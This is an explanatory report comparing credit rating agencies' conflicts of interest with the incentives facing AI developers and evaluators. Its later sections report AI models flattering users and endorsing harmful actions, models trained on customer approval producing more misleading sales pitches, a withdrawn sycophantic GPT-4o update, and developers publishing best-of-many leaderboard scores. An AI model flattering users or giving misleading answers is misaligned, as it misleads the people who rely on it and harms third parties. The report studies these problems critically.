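When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general change, such as a stronger economy, should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it cannot easily explain why S&P caught up. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

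The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved $51,000 a year in 1974 money. This is good evidence that the source of payment affects ratings, but the effect was tiny compared with the errors in mortgage ratings. The comparison also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. S&P may have been too strict when investors paid it, since a subscriber is more likely to complain about a bond that defaults than about a good one they missed.

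### A rival that issuers did not pay

Egan-Jones built its business on selling ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, studied what happened to S&P's ratings when Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. The sample contained 588 companies that S&P already rated when Egan-Jones began covering them between 1999 and 2011, according to a CFA Institute summary of the same title (2014).

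To measure credit risk independently of both agencies, Xia used a standard model that treats a company as failing when its assets are worth less than its debts. Before Egan-Jones arrived, S&P's ratings were only weakly related to the model's default probabilities. Afterwards, the ratings were three times as responsive to changes in credit risk. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades in the days around the announcement, which suggests the downgrades contained more news.

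Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite when Fitch, which issuers pay, took business from S&P and Moody's. An issuer cannot reward Egan-Jones for a high rating or stop it from publishing a low one, so S&P could not win clients by matching its leniency. S&P seems to have changed its behaviour only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. If S&P had been copying Egan-Jones, it should have responded to higher ratings too. Xia concludes that S&P was worried about its reputation.

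Egan-Jones chose when to start covering each company, however, and may have picked companies that investors were already worried about. S&P might have watched those companies more closely anyway. But other evidence suggests that the extra ratings were useful. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* (Li, 2025) found that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) shows that investors demand higher yields on bonds whose issuer-paid ratings are above the investor-paid ones.

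Egan-Jones had these effects even though it was probably no more accurate than S&P. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared it with each of three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings were better in general. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it also reversed its changes more often. Its main value may have been that issuers could not stop it from publishing its ratings.

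### Why investors may not buy ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp examined why too few investors may buy ratings, even if the ratings are useful. They used a version of their model in which investors buy the ratings and the agencies are honest. This version removes the bias from ratings shopping, because an investor deciding how much to bid has no reason to ignore a low rating.

Investors who haven't bought a rating can infer part of it from the security's market price. If those who have bought it bid eagerly, the price rises and everyone can see that the rating was good. Producing the rating costs the agency the same however many copies it sells, so each buyer pays more when there are fewer buyers.

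Suppose a rating costs $300,000 to produce and competition stops the agency from charging more than its costs. The rating is worth $10,000 to each buyer, minus $80 for every investor who buys it, because the security's price reflects more of the rating's information when more investors have it.

| Number of buyers | Cost to each buyer | Value to each buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30,000 | $9,200 |
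| 50 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 60 | $5,000 | $5,200 |
| 75 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 100 | $3,000 | $2,000 |

With fewer than 50 buyers, the rating costs more than it is worth, so investors drop out until none are left. Between 50 and 75, it is worth more than it costs, so others join. Above 75, some leave. The market can therefore settle at 75 buyers or at none, and it may stay at none because each investor expects the others not to buy. An issuer might have been willing to pay the whole $300,000. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that even biased ratings paid for by issuers could then give more accurate prices than no ratings.

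Large investors make a collapse less likely. An investor buying $200 million of a security can justify paying the full $300,000 for a rating that saves it from a 0.15% loss. Skreta and Veldkamp think investors of this size may be realistic for complex securities, since institutions buy most of them.

Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, is more pessimistic. In this model, the two kinds of agency compete directly. The investor-paid agency produces more accurate ratings, but free-riding helps keep it from taking over the market. Because the issuer-paid agency keeps rating the same securities, society pays twice for much of the same information and ends up worse off.

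### When investors want a particular answer

Investors may also want something other than accuracy. An investor who already owns a bond gains if its rating goes up, and one who has bet against it (a short position) gains if the rating goes down. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), by Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, describes an experiment testing whether these interests could influence an agency. Graduate business students acted as analysts and rated two companies using the output of a rating model. Some students learned that an important client owned the companies' securities, and others that the client had bet against them.

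The students gave higher ratings in the first case and lower ones in the second. The bias was smaller when they were told that most of the company's other investors were sophisticated, presumably because such investors would notice an inaccurate rating. Students have no careers or firms to protect, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the bias would be at a real agency. But agencies sometimes know what their clients own. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know whether its subscribers had long or short positions. In at least three instances, Sean Egan, its founder and main analyst, had received this information.

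Capital rules create a more lasting reason to want high ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) lists the capital requirements that American insurers then faced. An insurer needed $1.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds in the BBB range, but $4.60 for bonds in the BB range. Insurers therefore had reason to look for BBB-rated bonds that paid as much interest as BB bonds.

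Fazeli examined corporate bond ratings from 2013 to 2015. Among bonds that were similar in other recorded ways, Egan-Jones gave better ratings to those with higher yields, especially near the border between junk and investment grade, even though a high yield is normally a sign of risk. Moody's, which issuers paid, did not. The result fits the view that Egan-Jones was giving insurers the grades they wanted, but Egan-Jones may have had information about the bonds that the data did not include.

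### Ratings that only a few people can see

Life insurers now hold large amounts of debt with private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to selected parties. The NAIC, the insurance regulators' association, treats these ratings the same as public ones for capital requirements.

Insurers must give the NAIC a report explaining each private rating, but S&P Global (2026) notes that these reports are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning, and public filings don't identify which agencies an insurer has used. Insurers argue that private ratings protect sensitive information about borrowers. Secrecy also solves the free-rider problem, since nobody else can read the rating, but it removes the public scrutiny that might embarrass a careless agency.

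Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026) that life insurers' privately rated assets grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. Small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, Kroll (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to SEC figures cited in the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

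A change in the capital rules probably contributed to the growth. Until 2021 the NAIC had six grades, so a AAA bond and an A- bond had the same charge. It then introduced 20 grades, roughly one for each notch. BB+ and BB- bonds had both carried a charge of 4.46%, which fell to 3.15% for BB+ and rose to 6.02% for BB-. Each notch now had more effect on how much capital an insurer needed, and insurers holding the riskier bonds within the old grades needed more.

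### How inflated are private ratings?

Li, Oh and Ricciardi compared how often insurers recorded impairments on privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade. An impairment is an accounting loss on a bond that the insurer no longer expects to be paid in full. The privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to be impaired. Fewer than 1% of them were, but the study covered fairly calm years for credit. The difference equaled two or three rating notches, so a private BBB bond was about as risky as a public BB+ or BB bond (The Royal Gazette, *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*).

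Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often, even though more of those bonds got into trouble. Bonds that moved from a grade set by the NAIC's own staff to a private rating were upgraded more than four times as often as they were downgraded. The Columbia researchers calculated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if the private ratings matched public standards.

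An earlier NAIC study found a similar gap in 109 securities that NAIC staff had graded before an agency rated them privately. The private ratings averaged about three notches higher than the staff's grades at small agencies and 1.9 notches higher at large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. In 17 cases, the staff graded a security as junk and the agency rated it investment grade. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the study for "further editorial work" and hasn't published a new version.

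The NAIC comparison probably exaggerates how much more lenient agencies are than officials. An insurer has reason to seek a private rating if it thinks the staff's grade is too low, but it can keep a generous grade. Even honest agencies would seem lenient as a result, for the same reason that the best of several honest ratings is usually too high. This selection could also explain many of the upgrades in the Columbia study, but not why privately rated bonds later had more impairments.

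### Risk or illiquidity?

Private bonds are often hard to sell, and investors want extra interest for that even if the borrower is sound. A rating measures credit risk, so a bond with a high yield and a good rating has not necessarily been misrated. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) tried to separate the extra interest investors demand for this reason from the extra interest they demand when a rating is inflated.

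The two economists, both at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studied bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar terms. That is slightly more than the gap between public A- and BBB- bonds, so the private ratings would look three notches too high to anyone judging by yields alone.

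They then looked at defaults, counting a bond as defaulted when it fell into the NAIC's lowest grade. Over the whole sample, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, equivalent to one notch of inflation. Among the safer bonds, the difference was 1.3 points, or three notches. The paper calls these investment-grade bonds, but its main test uses only those rated about BBB+ or better.

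Drexler and Polacek measured illiquidity by how far prices fell when insurers sold their bonds. Selling a privately rated bond cost the equivalent of 0.11 percentage points of extra yield, plus another 0.36 points if insurers sold their entire holding. Together these account for 0.47 of the 1.26 points. One notch of extra default risk around BBB adds about 0.57 points, which leaves roughly 0.2 unexplained. The split is approximate, since the 0.11 figure is not statistically different from zero. Private ratings may also cause some of the illiquidity, because buyers find it harder to value a bond when they can't see or don't trust its rating.

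| | Li, Oh and Ricciardi | Drexler and Polacek |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of trouble | Impairment in the insurer's accounts | Fall to the NAIC's lowest grade |
| Private bonds compared with public ones | About twice as likely | 0.5 points more likely overall, 1.3 among safer bonds |
| Estimated inflation | Two to three notches | One notch overall, three among safer bonds |

Both estimates rest on few failures. In the Chicago data, 64 privately rated bonds defaulted, and the overall difference of 0.5 points was only weakly significant. The measure of default may also miss some failures, because an agency that is slow to downgrade a bond can keep it out of the lowest grade.

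The investors do not seem to have been misled. Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for a bond's yield, whether its rating was private no longer helped to predict default, because the price already reflected the risk that the rating understated.

They also tested why insurers used private ratings. Large insurers whose capital charges rose more under the 2021 reform bought more privately rated bonds, starting in 2018, after the NAIC had announced the new charges. If insurers had mainly wanted to protect confidential information, those that lost from the reform should have used private ratings about as much as those that gained. There was no clear effect among small insurers.

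Suppose an insurer buys $100 million of bonds that are privately rated BBB but deserve BB+. It holds about $1.5 million of capital against them instead of $3.15 million, and by the Chicago estimates it earns roughly $1.2 million more a year than it would from public BBB bonds. An accurate rating would more than double its capital charge and give it no new information. If the bonds fail, some of the loss may fall on life insurance and annuity customers, who had no say in choosing the agency.

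Having the user pay protects accuracy only if the user benefits from an accurate answer. A pension fund deciding whether to buy a bond usually does, but an insurer that has already judged the bond for itself and needs a grade to satisfy its regulator does not. AI users who prefer flattering answers may not benefit from accuracy either.

### The agencies' replies

KBRA and Morningstar DBRS say they apply the same standards to private and public ratings, and that both kinds have performed well. Morningstar DBRS called the Columbia paper's conclusions "severely flawed" and objected that the paper treated all agencies as one group. The data do not include which agency rated each bond, so a few lenient firms could account for much of the difference. Egan-Jones declined to comment.

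Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), writing for KBRA, replied in more detail. They pointed out that an impairment is an accounting entry, not a default, and that the study counted a one-dollar loss the same as a loss of millions. The study's researchers inferred the two-notch difference from impairments rather than observing it directly. They then applied it to every privately rated bond, although the evidence was strongest for speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about 10% of the total.

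KBRA's staff are right that this makes the capital estimate uncertain. The Chicago study, which came out later, avoids some of the objections because it doesn't use impairments. But it found the clearest inflation in the safer bonds and none in the riskier ones, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern KBRA described. Both studies found that private ratings are too high on average, but their results differ on which ratings are inflated.

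The Columbia researchers also reported that analysts at the agencies most active in private ratings had less experience and education than those at the big public agencies. KBRA's reply, which is hard to dispute, was that the big agencies had many very experienced analysts before 2008.

KBRA's other main argument was that the sums are small. It estimated the extra capital at about $4 billion, or 0.5% of the industry's total, which would lower the industry's capital ratio from 868% to 830% of the regulatory benchmark. That is a good reason to doubt that private ratings threaten the whole industry today. It is less reassuring about particular companies, since private ratings cover more than 20% of the rated credit portfolios at some insurers linked to investment firms. The estimate also measures missing capital in calm conditions, not losses in a recession.

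### Who pays for a private rating?

Drexler and Polacek describe private letter ratings as disclosed only to the investor who pays for them. If investors do pay for them, these ratings would be direct evidence that investor-paid ratings can be inflated. But KBRA discloses that issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters of debt securities pay it for ratings, and that subscribers pay for access to its website. The "insurers" here are probably firms that guarantee bonds, not the life insurers that buy them. The disclosure covers all of KBRA's ratings, so it doesn't show who pays for the private ones.

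Institutional Investor reports that private ratings go to both the issuer and a limited group of investors, so either side could be paying. Who pays may well vary from deal to deal. A 2026 opinion piece from NYU Stern still lists who pays the agency among the questions that private credit raises.

The distinction can also be hard to draw. Investment firms such as Apollo and KKR have insurance affiliates, and such firms often both arrange private loans and manage insurers' money, so the same group may be on both sides of a deal. Private ratings are therefore not a clean test of the investor-pays model, but they show that changing who pays may achieve little when borrower and lender both want a high grade.

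### Can regulators challenge the ratings?

Since 2019, the NAIC has required insurers to prove each year that a private rating exists, and since 2022 it has also required them to supply the agency's report explaining its reasoning. From 2024, an insurer that cannot produce the report must treat the bond as CCC-rated, with a capital charge of 23.8%. For $100 million of BBB bonds, that would raise the required capital from about $1.5 million to $23.8 million.

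In August 2024 the NAIC went further and approved a process for its staff to challenge a rating they consider an unreasonable measure of risk. Sources disagree about whether this power is in force. Drexler and Polacek give its starting date as January 1, 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit*, a review of the process, states that the January start "has been delayed". Drexler and Polacek cite a law firm's note from August 2024, so their date is probably the one originally planned. KBRA has an interest in the matter but would have little reason to invent a delay.

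The NAIC told Bloomberg in June 2026 that regulators can challenge ratings when appropriate. It may have meant state regulators' existing powers, since it was still developing a way to test whether agencies' ratings are suitable and possibly to bar firms with persistent problems. So the new challenge process was probably not yet operating.

When the process starts, staff will be able to compare a bond with similar bonds rated by other agencies, do their own analysis and check whether the bond's yield fits its grade. The yield should be a useful warning, because in the Chicago study it predicted defaults better than the private rating did. But a bond can have a high yield because it is hard to sell, so staff would still need to examine the borrower before overruling the agency.

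## Do AI developers face the incentives that the agencies faced?

People who ask an AI model for advice usually act on it themselves, and if anyone pays for it, they usually do. In that respect, an AI adviser is more like a rating agency paid by investors than like the agencies of 2006, which were paid by the sellers of the securities they rated. But life insurers sought high private ratings on bonds they were buying for themselves, and people may likewise want an AI model to approve a plan they have already chosen.

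### The two markets compared

| | Mortgage ratings before 2008 | AI advice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The bank selling the security | Usually the user or an employer, sometimes an advertiser or a shop |
| Who relies on the advice? | Investors and regulators | Usually the user, sometimes the shop's customers |
| Can a client switch after an unwelcome answer? | Yes, and the agency lost most of its fee | Yes, within minutes and at almost no cost |
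| How soon do errors show? | After years, in a housing slump | At once for faulty code, late or never for personal advice |
| Do rules make a favourable answer valuable? | Yes, through capital rules and investment limits | Rarely for advice, but new laws may do so for safety audits |

Users can switch between AI models more easily than banks could switch between rating agencies. Suppose three AI models each approve 20% of bad plans, and their errors are independent (which is doubtful). Someone who keeps asking until one model approves will get approval for 49% of bad plans. Someone who asks all three and follows the majority will be misled about only 10% of them. The first person shops for approval as the banks shopped for ratings, but also bears the loss from a bad plan, as investors did from a bad security.

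A single user has far less power over a developer than a bank had over an agency. A dozen banks brought the agencies most of their subprime deals, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No user can get a kinder answer by threatening to cancel a subscription, but a developer that trains its model on users' reactions still gives them what users like on average.

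Users are more likely to learn of an AI model's mistakes on some questions than on others. A programmer quickly finds out that code does not run, but someone who leaves a job on a model's advice never sees how staying would have turned out. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capability as a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after using it. In Bolton and colleagues' model of rating agencies, an agency inflates ratings when a failure is unlikely to expose it, and personal advice seldom fails in a way that clearly exposes the adviser.

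### Subscriptions, business contracts and advertising

A subscriber pays the same monthly fee regardless of what answers the model gives, so the developer's income depends on how long the subscriber stays. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel every month. The average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400 in total. If a more agreeable model cuts cancellations to 4.5%, that total rises to $444, which brings a developer with a million subscribers an extra $44 million. A more accurate model would bring in the same amount if it cut cancellations equally, so the incentive depends on which of the two qualities users notice.

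Businesses are often better able to notice accuracy. An insurer choosing a model to process claims can test two on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. If one model makes 50 mistakes and the other 80, and each mistake costs $100 to fix, the better model saves the insurer $3,000 per 1,000 claims, and the insurer gains nothing from flattery. Clients like this are probably the best reason to expect competition to make AI models more accurate, and the rating agencies had few of them.

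But these clients reward accuracy only on the tasks they check. A manager at the same insurer who asks the model whether a merger is wise may want support for a decision the board has already made.

Advertising separates the person who pays from the person who relies on the answer, as issuer-paid ratings did. If a hotel chain pays the developer and a traveller asks the model where to stay, the developer earns money from a company with an interest in the answer. OpenAI, which had relied on subscriptions and business customers for revenue, began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. A developer can keep advertisements separate from answers, much as agencies must now keep their sales staff away from their analysts. It would still earn more when people spend more time with the model, which gives it a reason to make the model pleasant to talk to.

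The same separation arises when a shop pays for an AI model that advises its customers. The shop wants to sell, and the customer wants the right product.

### Do people prefer an adviser that agrees with them?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. The best evidence that it attracts users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal actions.

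Their headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49 seems to be a gap in percentage points, in which case "49% more often" understates the difference. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the individual models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher. An average gap of 48 points puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

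The rates for advice and for harmful actions count only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user did. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice received such an answer. So the models usually sided with the user when they took a side, but they did not endorse most requests for advice.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dilemma in which Reddit readers had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of the writer's behaviour. In the third, people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with a model that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows how the sycophantic replies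 changed people's answers, compared with the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

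People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

The sycophantic replies affected people's judgment just as much whatever their tone or label, even though participants trusted a reply less when they believed that an AI had written it. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". If people recognised flattery, a stricter developer could win them over, as S&P won insurers that wanted a tougher rating than A.M. Best's. People who mistake flattery for a fair opinion are more like the trusting investors in the model by Bolton and colleagues.

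Part of the cost falls on someone who never used the model, such as the friend who does not get an apology.

The experiments do not show that flattery raises a developer's income. They measured what people said they would do after a single session, and nobody had to pay for a subscription or live with the advice for a year. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval only with disapproval, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. A model that questioned users tactfully might lose fewer of them than one that told them they were wrong.

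### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on commercial success. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about the news. For the sales task, training went as follows:

1. The model reads a real product description from Amazon and writes two sales pitches.
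2. Twenty simulated customers, each with a different personality and all played by GPT-4o-mini, say what they think of the pitches and choose one.
3. El and Zou train the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the method, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments.
4. The trained model competes against the original on products it has not seen.

Another AI model then checked the pitches against the product descriptions and counted the misleading ones. The results below are for the version with customer comments. A model no better than the original would win 50% of contests.

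| Model and task | Contests won against the original | Misleading output before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Harmful output rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across all the tasks, models and training methods, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

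El and Zou call this a race to the bottom, but that is too strong a description of most of their results. The trained Llama wrote about one more misleading pitch in every 300, far too few to explain why it won 56% of contests, so it must have improved mainly in honest ways. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misleading pitches rose by more than half while its sales hardly changed. Dishonesty was apparently a by-product of the training and not the source of the extra sales. Qwen's rate of false social media posts is more worrying because it nearly tripled, but Llama's rate fell on the same task.

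The experiment does illustrate how a model can get worse without anyone at the developer deciding to deceive. El and Zou chose only the measure of success, and training the models to do well on it made them worse. At Moody's and S&P, by contrast, managers knew they were loosening a standard or delaying a rating model.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

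In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as correctness and safety, and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users rarely press thumbs-down on an answer because it praises them, just as bankers had no reason to complain when an agency's assumptions were too lenient.

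Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then acted quickly. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and started restoring the old version on Monday. By the end of that week it had published two explanations. Moody's, by contrast, used its unpublished Aaa standard for about six years. OpenAI withdrew a version that users had preferred in trials, so short-term approval did not outweigh everything else.

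The reversal was probably fast largely because the flattery was so obvious. Hundreds of millions of people could see it in their own conversations. A milder version might have stayed in use, and Cheng and colleagues found high rates of endorsement in models developers had not withdrawn.

### Has sycophancy fallen since?

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks and said it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to make the model less sycophantic. Developers publish the results of sycophancy tests in system cards, which describe how they tested a major new model.

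Whether a model has improved depends on the test. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of how models respond to requests for personal advice. Cheng, who led the work on ELEPHANT, is also a co-author of this paper. OpenAI's report and this result can both be true, because a model can stop giving in to factual errors and still side with the user in personal disputes. The paper also notes that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

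Researchers have most often studied the kind of sycophancy that is easy to measure. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual mistakes, while only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as applying a lower standard to the user's work. Clients who pay for accuracy will mostly notice the factual kind, so competition for them could reduce it without reducing flattery in personal advice. Ye and colleagues also report that 94% of 106 experts agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem in current models.

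O'Brien (2026) reported in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* that no developer commented directly on the Science paper when it appeared, though Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Some remedies look simple. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. But Cheng told O'Brien that developers might have to retrain their models to change which answers the models tend to give, and users might like the retrained models less.

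### Publishing the best of many scores

Developers also compete for good test results. Here they are in the position of the banks, since they want a high grade to show customers. The best-known source of grades is Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into a score for each model.

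*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that the site let a few favoured developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that customers could use the version whose score was published.

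The bias is the same as when an issuer publishes the highest of several honest ratings. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Even gaps of 5 to 20 points on this leaderboard attract public discussion, according to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025).

Real versions differ in quality, and trying several before releasing the best is ordinary product development. The bias comes from publishing the score the developer used to choose the version. Scoring the chosen version on a new round of votes would remove most of that bias.

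Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test privately, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score would expose shopping for scores, as disclosure does in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of ratings. Several members of Singh's team work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard and would gain from these changes. The team's evidence ends in April 2025, so the site may work differently now.

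Developers can also use past votes and questions to prepare, much as banks used S&P's own mortgage model to design their deals. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiment, raising the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar questions.

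Some evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest. Scale AI, for instance, has sold training data to developers and also ranked their models. Bansal and Maini simulated two such firms, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each firm answered the same 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained a separate copy of a third model on each firm's answers. When the firms compared the two copies on 805 new questions, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred it only 39% of the time. Each firm favoured a style it had taught, even though neither was trying to please a client. Bansal and Maini saw no sign of this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

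### Developers that pay their own auditors

The closest parallel to issuer-paid ratings is the market for safety audits. A developer usually decides whether to have an outside evaluation, who will do it, how much the evaluators may see and how long they have. The developer often pays them too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this directly with the rating agencies. If developers can shop around, evaluators have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business.

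Kalkar and colleagues propose to keep the developers' money but take away their choice. Their plan has several parts:

- A law would make developers pay fees in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale.
- One body would decide which evaluators are qualified and review the quality of their work. A separately governed administrator would hold the money and assign the evaluations.
- Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the tests. The administrator would judge competence before comparing prices, and rotate the work among qualified firms.
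- A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement.
- Evaluators would receive payment for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. They would not earn more for finding more failures.

Parts of this have American precedents. Public companies pay compulsory fees that fund the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their products.

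The plan resembles Senator Franken's proposal for assigned ratings, but an evaluator's record would be more informative than a rating agency's was before the crisis. Many AI tests can be repeated within weeks, and the plan sets aside money for repeating them, so reviewers could often tell a careful evaluator from a careless one. The record would be less informative for catastrophic risks, because the absence of a disaster reveals little about whether the evaluator was right or lucky.

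Assigned evaluators could also all make the same mistake, as the rating agencies did about house prices. That shared error did more of the damage than banks shopping for a AAA rating, which Kalkar and colleagues blame for the inflated ratings. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the matter, since they work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the same worry about auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess, though it cites financial auditors before 2008, not the rating agencies. It suggests that insurers or regulators might pay instead, and recommends more research before choosing a model. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits, but AIG had the same reason and still misjudged the risk of CDOs.

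New laws could make a favourable audit more valuable. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year. California passed a law in September 2026 that will have the state designate qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use one. A compulsory audit is useful to a developer even if it is superficial, just as an inaccurate AAA rating still satisfied the capital rules. A developer free to choose its auditor would therefore have a reason to prefer an undemanding one.

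Most of the arrangements are voluntary for now. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic agreed with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues report that there have already been disputes over publishing the findings.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire by December 31 an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The commitments implement a non-binding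 accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor.

Under this agreement, the companies hire the auditors themselves. Because only six companies have signed it, a specialist audit firm could easily come to depend on one or two of them. Few small AI auditors could meet the limit that applies to American rating agencies, which caps the share of revenue from a single client at 10%. A large consulting firm could, but it may hope to sell the same developer other services or to build its own business on the developer's models.

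## Would AI advisers from rival developers catch one another's mistakes?

AI models from rival developers often make the same mistakes, and the most accurate models seem to share more of theirs than weaker ones do. A second adviser still catches some of the first one's errors, but far fewer than it would if the two erred independently. Competition could also stop developers from steering users towards the developers' own interests. A recent theorem shows how this could work, but it requires developers to have different interests, and they all have an incentive to flatter users.

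### How often rival models are wrong together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on Stanford's Helm and 349 on one run by the company Hugging Face.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
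| Same wrong answer, if models guess at random | 33% | 13% |
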